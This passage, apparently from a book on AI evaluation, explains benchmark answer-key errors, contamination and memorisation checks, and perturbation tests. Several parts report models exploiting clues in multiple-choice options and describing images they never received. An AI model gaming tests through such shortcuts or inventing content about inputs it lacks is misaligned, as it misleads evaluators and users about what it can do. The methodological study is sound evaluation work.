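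Errors in the answer key weaken the evidence from a mismatch more than the evidence from a match. In the earlier four-option question, a model that understands answers correctly 95% of the time and a guesser 25%. If 30% of the keys are wrong, the model that understands agrees with the key only about 67% of the time, while the guesser still agrees 25% of the time. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 instead of 3.8. A mismatch has a ratio of 0.44 (0.33 ÷ 0.75) instead of 0.07, so it lowers a 50% probability of understanding to 31% instead of 6%.

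Errors can also change how models rank, though small samples make this hard to judge. On all 100 virology questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 57%. On the 43 questions without errors, Llama led by 93% to 91%, a difference of one question.

To avoid checking every question by hand, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave each question to several leading models and inspected only those on which at least one model disagreed with the key. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they found 26 badly written questions and one wrong answer in the key. One of the badly written questions starts with ten stalls of cows and then divides some new cows among "the twenty stalls". The 27 flawed questions made up 9% of the sample, whereas leading models were missing only about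 5% of GSM8K at the time.

Vendrow and colleagues did the same for 14 other benchmarks and called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. Models still made some real mistakes. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested in early 2025 said that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. Before the cleaning, a developer could have dismissed such mistakes as errors in the answer key.

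This method finds a wrong key only if some model disagrees with it. If the key were that the two streams of air arrive together, and every model had learned the same claim, nobody would inspect the question. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their counts as lower bounds.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Hard benchmarks are especially vulnerable to wrong answer keys. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected difficult questions from experts in many fields and rejected any that leading models could already answer. Questions with wrong keys usually pass this filter, because a model's answer nearly always differs from a wrong key.

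The effect can be strong. Suppose, for example, that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. Models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly and match the wrong keys on 5% of the others. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions but only two or three of the 50 bad ones. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% of the submissions to about 20% of the finished benchmark.

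Several groups have since audited the exam, which has 2,500 questions. FutureHouse, a research organisation, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 16 wrong or unphysical answers among 99 questions. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard.

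In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the entire exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question repeatedly, and a second group of experts decided whether to keep it. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Experts repaired 1,143 more, and the remaining 689 are still uncertain, some because the experts disagreed and others because nobody available knew enough to settle them. Some of the repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so these counts don't mean that three-quarters of the keys are wrong.

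One key that was wrong concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes tokens and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question asked for the acceptance rate if the same model does both jobs. The key put it below 1, on the grounds that computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. But in theory the chance of accepting a token is

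min(1, P_target ÷ P_draft),

and if the two probabilities are equal, this is exactly 1.

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed, and from 33% to 43% on the whole exam, excluding questions with images. But they had used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions to trust and how to repair them, so the new key may be biased towards answers that models tend to give.

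### Six physics benchmarks

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists determine why 308 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were marked wrong on six benchmarks. The question or key was faulty in 194 cases, and the grader rejected a correct answer in 95. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The model made a mistake in only 19 cases.

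GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The auditors had checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt, and removing questions a model fails raises its score whether or not they are flawed. The original score corresponds to about 96 right answers, and 96 out of the remaining 116 would be 83%. The removals alone could therefore explain the whole rise, and the rise is only as trustworthy as the auditors' verdicts on those 86 questions.

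CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, provides better evidence. The auditors reviewed every question regardless of the model's answers, repaired 29, removed one, and used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs only added a missing assumption, so part of the rise may come from clearer questions rather than corrected answer keys. One round of corrections may also not be enough, since auditors later found flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that experts had already screened.

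### Expert agreement as a ceiling

Testers can also estimate how many keyed answers are wrong without checking each one. For GPQA, a benchmark of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, experts answered questions written by other experts in the same field. The answering experts agreed with the writer on 65% of the full collection. In a quarter of the disagreements, the answering expert's comments showed that they had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the estimate to 65% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 74%.

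This gives a rough ceiling for the score. If the keys for the other 26% were all wrong, a model that understood the science perfectly would score about 74%. A model that scored 90% would have matched at least 16 of the 26 wrong keys in every hundred questions, so it would have to be good at predicting the question writers' mistakes or have seen the key. The real ceiling is probably higher, because experts also make mistakes they don't notice.

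Most developers report scores on a smaller "diamond" set. It contains only questions on which both experts agreed with the writer, or one agreed and the other had made a clear mistake. Its ceiling should be between 74% and 100%, probably near the top of that range, unless experts often reached the keyed answer by faulty reasoning.

An answer key can still be usable when the question is flawed. One physics question in GPQA contains a faulty formula, but an expert could still find the intended answer by checking which options met certain general conditions. So a model that matches the key on a faulty question may have worked out what the question's writer meant.

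### When the experts were wrong

An answer key can contain errors even when leading specialists wrote it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day. Many were variations on published work, such as repeating for a four-dimensional spacetime a calculation published for five dimensions. The organisers asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess and gave the problems to five AI agents, which are models with tools for tasks such as searching the web and running programs.

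At first the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, appeared to have failed several problems. The organisers took these back to the physicists who had contributed them, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than three dollars a problem.

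These reversals are better evidence of competence than ordinary right answers. A mistaken calculation can produce almost any number, so it is very unlikely to match the one a physicist reached after fixing an unrelated slip. Remembering the physicists' original solutions can't explain the matches either, because the agents would have repeated the physicists' errors. Even against the corrected key, two weaker agents got the four-dimensional problem wrong because they used the published five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

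Disagreements with Astra prompted the re-examination, so an error that Astra and a physicist shared would have gone unnoticed. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared error a little more likely. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so another run might produce a slightly different score.

### Mistakes that most sources repeat

Correcting an answer key doesn't correct the texts a model learned from. If most texts on flight wrongly state that air splitting at the front of a wing meets again at the back edge, a model that reproduces the most common answer will repeat the error. A question that most sources get wrong can therefore be unusually informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that only repeats what it has read answers correctly 10% of the time, and a model that understands airflow does so 80% of the time. A right answer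 then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises a 50% probability of understanding to 89%.

The question becomes a weaker test as the correction spreads. Many physics teachers and aviation websites now present the equal-times story as a mistake. If 70% of the texts on the question now give the correct answer, a model that repeats them will be right about 70% of the time. The ratio then falls to 0.80 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.1, and a right answer is almost no evidence of understanding. The model may have memorised the correction, just as many people know that the story is a myth but can't say what keeps a plane up.

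Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, built a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories from popular misconceptions. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3, a leading model of the time, answered that you may develop arthritis. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely given the text that the model learned from. GPT-3 also got 1,241 × 123 wrong, but that was because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough, whereas a model produces imitative falsehoods because it has learned its training text well.

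The best model Lin and colleagues tested, GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. The researchers counted "No comment" as truthful, since it asserts nothing false. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered only that you smash a mirror, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. They expected larger models to be less truthful because such models are better at learning what people write, including false beliefs.

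The way TruthfulQA chose its questions could also explain why larger models did worse. It tried a first batch on GPT-3 and dropped the questions GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the remaining 437 might have been hard because of some quirk of phrasing. To test this, the paper used questions with exactly the same sentence structure that didn't involve misconceptions. Larger models did better on these, so phrasing is unlikely to be the main cause.

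Lin and colleagues also had an outside researcher check their own answer key. The researcher disagreed with it on 7 of 100 sampled questions, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the researcher's mistakes.

Later models improved on these results, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained partly on people's ratings of its answers. They still scored well below the person, but the improvement fits Lin and colleagues' suggestion that other kinds of training would help more than size alone. TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. Its questions and reference answers have been online since 2021, so a recent model may do well only because they were in its training data.

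### What it means to match a wrong key

Once auditors have identified wrong keys, a tester can use them to look for memorisation. Suppose a benchmark has ten wrong keys, and a model picks the keyed option on eight of those questions. Suppose also that a model which has memorised the benchmark picks the keyed option 90% of the time, and that a model which answers from an understanding of the subject picks it 10% of the time. These numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio for memorisation is

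(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) ÷ (0.1⁸ × 0.9²) = 9⁶ ≈ 531,000.

Each match multiplies the odds of memorisation by nine and each mismatch divides them by nine, so eight matches and two mismatches multiply the odds by nine to the sixth power, or about 531,000. Even a tester who had put the chance of memorisation at one in a thousand should now put it above 99%. The model may still understand the subject, but its score on this benchmark is no longer good evidence that it does.

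The calculation assumes that a model which hasn't memorised the key has little reason to pick the keyed option. This is plausible if the error is arbitrary. In some MMLU questions, for instance, the original source gives B as the answer and the key has C. It is not plausible if the keyed option is a common misconception, like the one about the two streams of air. If models that haven't memorised the benchmark choose such options 60% of the time, the ratio is

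(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) ÷ (0.6⁸ × 0.4²) ≈ 1.6.

The same eight matches now raise a 50% probability of memorisation only to 62%.

Gema and colleagues found possible memorisation in MMLU. In professional law and formal logic, models chose the keyed answer about as often on flawed questions as on sound ones, or more often. But "flawed" includes unclear questions and questions with two right answers, as well as wrong keys. Many of the law questions, for example, assume American law without mentioning it, and a model that answers according to American law could choose the keyed answer without having seen the question. Counting only the questions with arbitrary errors in the key would give a much clearer result.

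## Finding out whether the answers were memorised

A model that repeatedly matches arbitrary errors in an answer key has probably seen the key. But if the key has no errors, a model that has memorised every answer gets the same score as one that has worked them all out. To tell the two apart, testers can look for the questions in the training data, check what the model can recall, or compare its scores on old and new questions. They can also train a model on test questions and measure how much its score rises.

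### How test questions reach a model

Benchmark makers usually publish their questions on the web, where developers also get much of their training text. Suppose a test contains the question "A train travels 60 miles in 90 minutes. What is its average speed?" The software that collects web pages may pick up the benchmark's own file, with the answer (40 miles an hour) next to the question. It may also pick up a worksheet that asks the same question about a bus, a forum where students argue about the answer, or a blog post that works through the solution. Later in training, developers often use collections of practice problems, some of which contain adapted benchmark questions.

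Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from the training data. This misses copies without the string, such as a question that a student pastes into a forum. Cleaning the training data also doesn't help if the model can search the web during the test.

### Searching for matching text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model's training data, so they search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all, and searched the web for the opening of each one. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's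 eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated.

Translation or even light rewording defeats the method. A twenty-word question contains thirteen overlapping sequences of eight words, and replacing just the seventh and fourteenth words changes all of them.

The method can also flag questions that the model hasn't memorised. A match shows that a question is on the web now, but the page may have appeared after the model's training ended, or the developer may have filtered it out. Even if the question was in the training data, the model may not have memorised it. Reddy M and Karmakar treat 13.8% as a lower bound on how many of the questions are online, but the share a model has memorised could be higher or lower.

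### Testing what a model can recall

Another approach is to give the model part of a test question and ask for the rest. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *KMMMU*, tried this with a benchmark of 3,466 questions from Korean exams, each with an image. They gave three models the first 35% of each longer question, along with its image. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3 Pro nearly always refused to continue. Gemini 3 Flash usually tried, but its continuations were seldom close to the original. Another model scored their accuracy from 0 to 100, and the averages for different exams ranged from 7 to 19. Telling Gemini 3 Flash the exam's name and year didn't consistently help.

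This is weak evidence of memorisation, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. A tester can't learn what a model remembers from a refusal. Also, Lee and colleagues built the benchmark from 68,214 questions by removing every one that any of four models answered correctly. Two of the four were earlier Gemini models. The filtering would have removed most of the questions whose answers those models had memorised.

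Reddy M and Karmakar used a much easier recall test on their 513 MMLU questions. They hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the missing one. Separately, they blanked out the longest content word in the question and asked the model to fill it in. They flagged a question if the model's guess shared at least half its words with the hidden option or if the model found the exact missing word. On average across six models, they flagged 72.5% of the questions.

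They argue that a model that had never seen the questions would almost never pass. They put the chance of a half-matching option at about 5% and the chance of the right word at about 0.002%. But the second figure assumes the model picks a word at random from its whole vocabulary. Anyone who reads "A train ____ 60 miles in 90 minutes" is likely to think of "travels", even if they have never seen the question.

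Hidden options can be just as predictable. One group of MMLU questions describes two actions and asks whether each is morally wrong. The four options are the four possible combinations, so a careful reader can work out the fourth from any three. Only 14% of the models' answers matched the hidden option exactly, compared with 46% under the looser standard.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 also look like a scoring error. It never reproduced a hidden option or a missing word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of half-matches, 76.6%. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a diffuse kind of memory. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program compared each option with a long reply, which would contain many of the same words but never match exactly. The model also scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions in a related experiment, although its developer reports about 91%. Leaving DeepSeek-R1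 out lowers the average only slightly, to 71.7%.

A recall test needs its own likelihood ratio, which is how often models pass the test on questions they have seen divided by how often they pass it on questions they can't have seen. Reddy M and Karmakar didn't try their test on new questions, so the second rate is unknown. Suppose models pass the test on 72.5% of the questions they have seen. The ratio would be 14.5 if they passed it on 5% of new questions, which would be strong evidence of memorisation, but only 1.2 if they passed it on 60%. Guessing a hidden option therefore doesn't prove memorisation, although an exact copy of a long, arbitrary wrong option would be hard to explain any other way.

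The MMLU and KMMMU results don't contradict each other. They involve different models and benchmarks, and filling in one word is far easier than reciting two-thirds of a question.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used a test of intermediate difficulty. They showed twelve models only the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write each question. Another model judged whether the result matched the original. The best two models succeeded on about 26% of the questions and the worst on 9%. Models that reconstructed more questions also answered more questions correctly. Memorisation could explain this, but a more capable model would also be better at inferring a question from options such as four drug names.

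Each model was more accurate on the questions it could reconstruct, by 7.4 percentage points on average. But most correct answers were to questions the model couldn't reconstruct. Questions it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct made up 56% to 71% of all questions, depending on the model, while those it both answered correctly and reconstructed made up 7% to 25%. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity doesn't account for most of the score. The evidence points that way, but a model may have memorised which answer goes with a question and still be unable to reconstruct the question from its options.

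### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified provides more direct evidence. It is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the tasks, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

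The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

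There are about 82 of these flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the tasks except these would score about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

GPT-5.2, however, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes without ever seeing the benchmark. The source makes little difference to how we should judge its score, because either way it had information the task was supposed to withhold.

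OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to find a prompt that worked. It published one clear case for each:

- **GPT-5.2**, given a task number and part of the description of a login bug, produced the exact lines of code that fixed it.
- **Claude Opus 4.5**, made by Anthropic, named the right file and function in an astronomy library and quoted four lines of code, along with the comment above them, word for word.
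- **Gemini 3 Flash**, made by Google, got only a task number. It described a bug in the checking of usernames and gave the corrected pattern.

The second case is weaker evidence than the other two. The lines that Claude quoted were the ones the fix deleted, so they were in the old version of the code, which the benchmark gives to the model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini reproduced the solution itself. OpenAI selected these examples and didn't publish a count of how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so the examples show that memorisation happened but not how much it raised any model's score.

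OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete solution. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

A tester who writes new questions doesn't need to know what is in the training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues commissioned about 1,200 new problems similar in difficulty to those in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, called GSM1k, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both. Models that assigned especially high probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops,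 which suggests that memorisation was part of the reason.

For a model that gets about 80% right on both the old and new questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about three points either way. A drop of two points could therefore be chance, but a drop of eight is unlikely to be. The new questions must also be as hard as the old ones, or a lower score could be due to harder questions rather than memorised answers to the old ones.

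New questions can rule out that a model memorised particular items, but not that it learned a routine for a type of problem. A model that has seen thousands of questions about trains may have learned to divide the first number by the second, and a new train question won't reveal this. GSM-Symbolic, a later benchmark, instead changes the names and numbers in old problems, which raises other issues. New questions also stop being new once someone publishes them, because later models may be trained on them.

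Testers can keep their questions private to keep them useful for longer, but a tester who uses a company's online service still has to send the questions to the company. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks for evidence that privacy helps. They called a benchmark saturated when the top five models' scores were too close for the test to separate them. By this measure, 29 of the benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones.

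Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and a small number of questions predicted saturation better than public access did. If leaked answers were the main cause of saturation, private benchmarks ought to take longer to saturate, so this suggests another cause. Models may be getting better at the tasks, or developers may be training them on similar problems without having the actual questions.

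But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all public benchmarks saturate and only a quarter of private ones do, two or more of the four would still be saturated about 26% of the time, so a sample this small could easily miss a large difference. Saturation is also an indirect measure of contamination, because a leak that raised the scores of all five top models by ten points could leave the gaps between them unchanged. Akhtar and colleagues' finding is a reason not to treat privacy as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that contamination has no effect on scores.

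### Training on the test deliberately

None of these checks measures how much exposure to test questions raises a score. Researchers can measure this by adding test questions to one model's training data and comparing its score with that of a model that never saw them.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch. The training data included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to about ten copies did no better than models trained on none. Scores jumped at around 100 copies.

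A hundred copies made up a large share of the training text, about 2% for the largest model (344 million parameters) and about 20% for the smallest. Commercial models are far larger and may memorise text after fewer repetitions, so the threshold of 100 can't be assumed to apply to them.

The gains vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. They also shrank when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, a model always writes the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes picks others. Raising the temperature from zero to one cut the scores of lightly contaminated models roughly in half and those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

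One reason is that a model reciting a solution can lose its place after a single wrong token. If it has a 99.5% chance of getting each token right, it will recite a 50-token solution perfectly 78% of the time but a 400-token solution only 13% of the time. Someone who understands the problem can recover from a slip. But these small models could hardly solve any MATH problems on their own, so the experiment doesn't show how memory and real ability combine in a stronger model.

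*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used larger models and removed ability from the comparison. Each of its 2,048 programming questions had a unique code and four options. Singh assigned the right options in a secret list, so a model that hadn't seen the list could only guess, however well it reasoned. Singh then trained two versions of each model, one on half of the answers and the other on the remaining half. Each question could serve as its own control because one version had seen its answer and the other hadn't.

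Each answer appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats. Model versions trained without an answer scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give. The table shows how many percentage points training on the answer added to the score.

| Model and programming language | Original question | Reworded | Renamed tables or fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
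| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Rewording removed the effect of memorisation in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment but left it almost intact in Singh's, probably because the models had memorised different things. In Schaeffer's experiment, they had learned long passages of text, and a changed opening no longer led into the right passage. In Singh's, they had learned which option went with which code, and the code stayed the same in every version of the question. Rewording a question may therefore leave in place the detail that triggers the memorised answer, such as an unusual name or a distinctive set of options.

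The sizes of the gains depend on Singh's choices. Singh stored the extra training in an add-on to each model and ran the add-on at between 28% and 44% of full strength. The study shows that exposure alone can raise a score, but not how much it has raised any particular model's MMLU score.

### Having seen an answer and understanding it

Contamination doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding. Most people who understand why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees first saw the proof in a textbook. If someone asks them for it, their answer could come from memory, from understanding or from both.

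A right answer to a memorised question has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should neither raise nor lower the probability that the model understands. The evidence has to come from other questions, and it can be favourable even when contamination is likely. For example, the leading models of 2024 could easily have seen GSM8K in training, but they did about as well on the new problems in GSM1k.

A model's memory of a test can get worse while its ability improves. Schaeffer and colleagues gave their contaminated models further training on MATH's separate practice problems. Heavily contaminated models became worse at predicting the solutions to the test problems they had memorised, but in 14 of 17 comparisons the same training improved predictions for altered problems that the models had never seen. A tester who used only the original test would have concluded that the training had made the models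 worse.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest protection against memorised answers is a question that has no known answer. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, for example, give 12 such pairs. If u(n) is the largest number possible with n points, Erdős conjectured that u(n) grows only slightly faster than n. More precisely, for every ε > 0, however small,

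u(n) ≤ n^(1+ε)

once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. According to The Decoder's report *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The disproof means that for some fixed ε, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that break the limit.

No training text could have contained the answer, because nobody had found it. Most of what mathematicians had written about the conjecture treated it as probably true, so a model that repeated the prevailing view would have got the answer wrong.

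In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both it and a later 76,000-line version.

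If a model proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, it couldn't have memorised the whole proof, and it couldn't have guessed it, because Lean would reject the proof if even one of its millions of steps were invalid. Checking the proof also wouldn't depend on an answer key that might be wrong. People would only need to confirm that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. A model without a considerable grasp of the mathematics would have almost no chance of success, so the likelihood ratio is very large.

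Memory still played a part, as it does for any mathematician. Both proofs could draw on techniques from a large published literature, and combining known methods in new ways is a normal part of research. An extensive search may also have helped. A system that can test each step with a proof checker can fail many times before it succeeds, so its success is evidence about the model and the checker together. A verified proof is valid however many attempts failed, but a tester would need to count the failures to estimate how often the model solves problems of this kind.

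The proofs are also evidence only about the concepts they use. It would be surprising if a model that can handle the zeros of the zeta function couldn't do school algebra, because the proof uses algebra throughout. But the model may still accept any three-line poem about a frog as a haiku, and the proof isn't evidence that it understands virology or contract law. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was also internal to OpenAI, so the result may not apply to the models the company sells.

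Human guidance complicates the Riemann case further. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge, who describes steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is much stronger evidence that Claude understands the concepts involved if Claude supplied the central idea than if Alpöge did, because a model that was good at carrying out other people's plans might have done the rest. Guidance can't be the whole explanation, since expert mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than 160 years without finding a proof. A record of who proposed each step would help to establish how much Claude contributed, and so would giving Claude other unsolved problems in number theory to work on alone.

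## Changing the question to see whether the answer follows

Few testers have an unsolved problem to use, or a way to check its solution, but anyone can change an ordinary question and see what happens to the answer. If a model answers by applying a concept, its answers should depend on the details relevant to that concept and on nothing else. If a tester removes information needed to apply the concept, the model should no longer be able to give the right answer. If the tester changes an irrelevant detail, such as a name, the answer should stay the same, and if the tester changes a relevant one, the answer should change to match.

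Suppose a test includes the question "A train travels 60 miles in 90 minutes. What is its average speed?" The options are 40 miles an hour, 40 miles a minute, 90 miles an hour and two-thirds of a mile an hour. Here are five ways to alter it:

| Change | Answer from a model that understands average speed | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the question and show only the options | A guess, right about 25% of the time over many such questions | If it is right much more often, the options contain clues or the model remembers them |
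| Replace "40 miles an hour" with "none of these" | None of these | "40 miles a minute": it picks whatever looks most like the answer it expected |
| Change the wording and numbers: "How fast is a ferry that takes 75 minutes to cover 20 miles?" | 16 miles an hour | 40: it is repeating the old answer |
| Add "Last year the same journey took 100 minutes" | 40 miles an hour | 36: it uses a number because the number is there |
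| Add "On this planet, an hour has 45 minutes" | 30 miles an hour | 40: it follows the usual rule and ignores the new one |

A model could answer the ferry question correctly by following a routine such as "multiply the miles by 60 and divide by the minutes". Changing the length of an hour to 45 minutes can expose the routine, because it would still give 40, which is now wrong.

### Hiding the question or the picture

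If a model still answers correctly without the information it should need, it may have memorised the answer or found a shortcut. The 2024 essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that picked out skin cancers in photographs. One of its main cues was a ruler in the photograph, because harmless growths were less often photographed with one.

In multiple-choice tests, the options can contain a clue like the ruler. Test writers often make wrong options by altering the right one, so the right one tends to have the most in common with the others. In the train question, two options contain "40" and three are in miles an hour, so someone who had never seen the question could pick "40 miles an hour".

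*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. On many of the benchmarks, most models could use the options alone to beat random guessing, and larger models seemed better at this. A few models did worse than random guessing because clues in the options pointed to a wrong one.

Such tests usually encourage guessing. The instructions in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), for example, tell the model to use "any strategy necessary". A high score then shows that the clues exist, but not that the model relies on them when it can see the question. The model may also be using real knowledge. From the options "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France", anyone who knows some geography can work out both the question and the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding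 flaws in multiple-choice tests, also has the model guess the missing question, and a second model checks the guess.

A recent and unusually detailed removal test used video. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, gave Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash questions from six video benchmarks, with and without the videos. Without them it kept about half its score. That figure makes the videos look less important than they were, because guessing alone earns some points. A fairer measure is

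share kept = (score without video − chance) ÷ (score with video − chance).

On the benchmark EgoSchema, where random guessing would score 20%, the model scored 80.6% with the videos and 47.6% without them. So removing the videos left it with 27.6 of its 60.6 points above chance, or a little over 45%. It kept 12% on another benchmark, Perception Test, and an average of 29% across all six benchmarks.

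In another test, Piercy and colleagues showed the model the videos but hid the questions and options, and told it to choose a letter. Its score fell to about chance, so it wasn't favoring letters that happened to be correct more often. Shuffling the options changed no score by more than 1.3 points. So when the model answered without the videos, it must have been using what the questions and options said. It may have relied on common sense about what people usually do in such videos, on clues in the options or on memory. Piercy and colleagues don't claim to know which.

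In a removal test, the scoring program can also make a model look more dependent on the missing material than it is. When a model answered QBench-Video without the videos, the official program rejected 562 of the 868 answers because the model had put the letter in brackets, and the resulting score was 17%. A more tolerant program scored the same answers at 51%, above the 37% expected from guessing.

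*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a more dramatic result from six image and video benchmarks, three of them in medicine and microscopy. Models described images they had never received and reasoned from those descriptions. For every model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the improvement from adding them. But this comparison doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. A model that scored 25% by guessing without images and 45% with them would show the same pattern, even though all of its above-chance performance came from the images.

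A score without the picture also shows only how well a model can answer when it has no picture to use. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether a model that had the picture used it. On EgoSchema, adding the videos raised Gemini's score by 33 points, so it was clearly using them for many of the questions.

Testers can also remove the answer options and change nothing else. When this was done on EgoSchema, Gemini's score fell from 80.6% to 22.6% or 30.2%, depending on which of two AI judges marked its free answers. When another model matched the same answers to the closest option, 73.9% were right. Much of the apparent drop therefore came from strict marking. But matching is generous, because a vague answer may be closest to the right option by luck.

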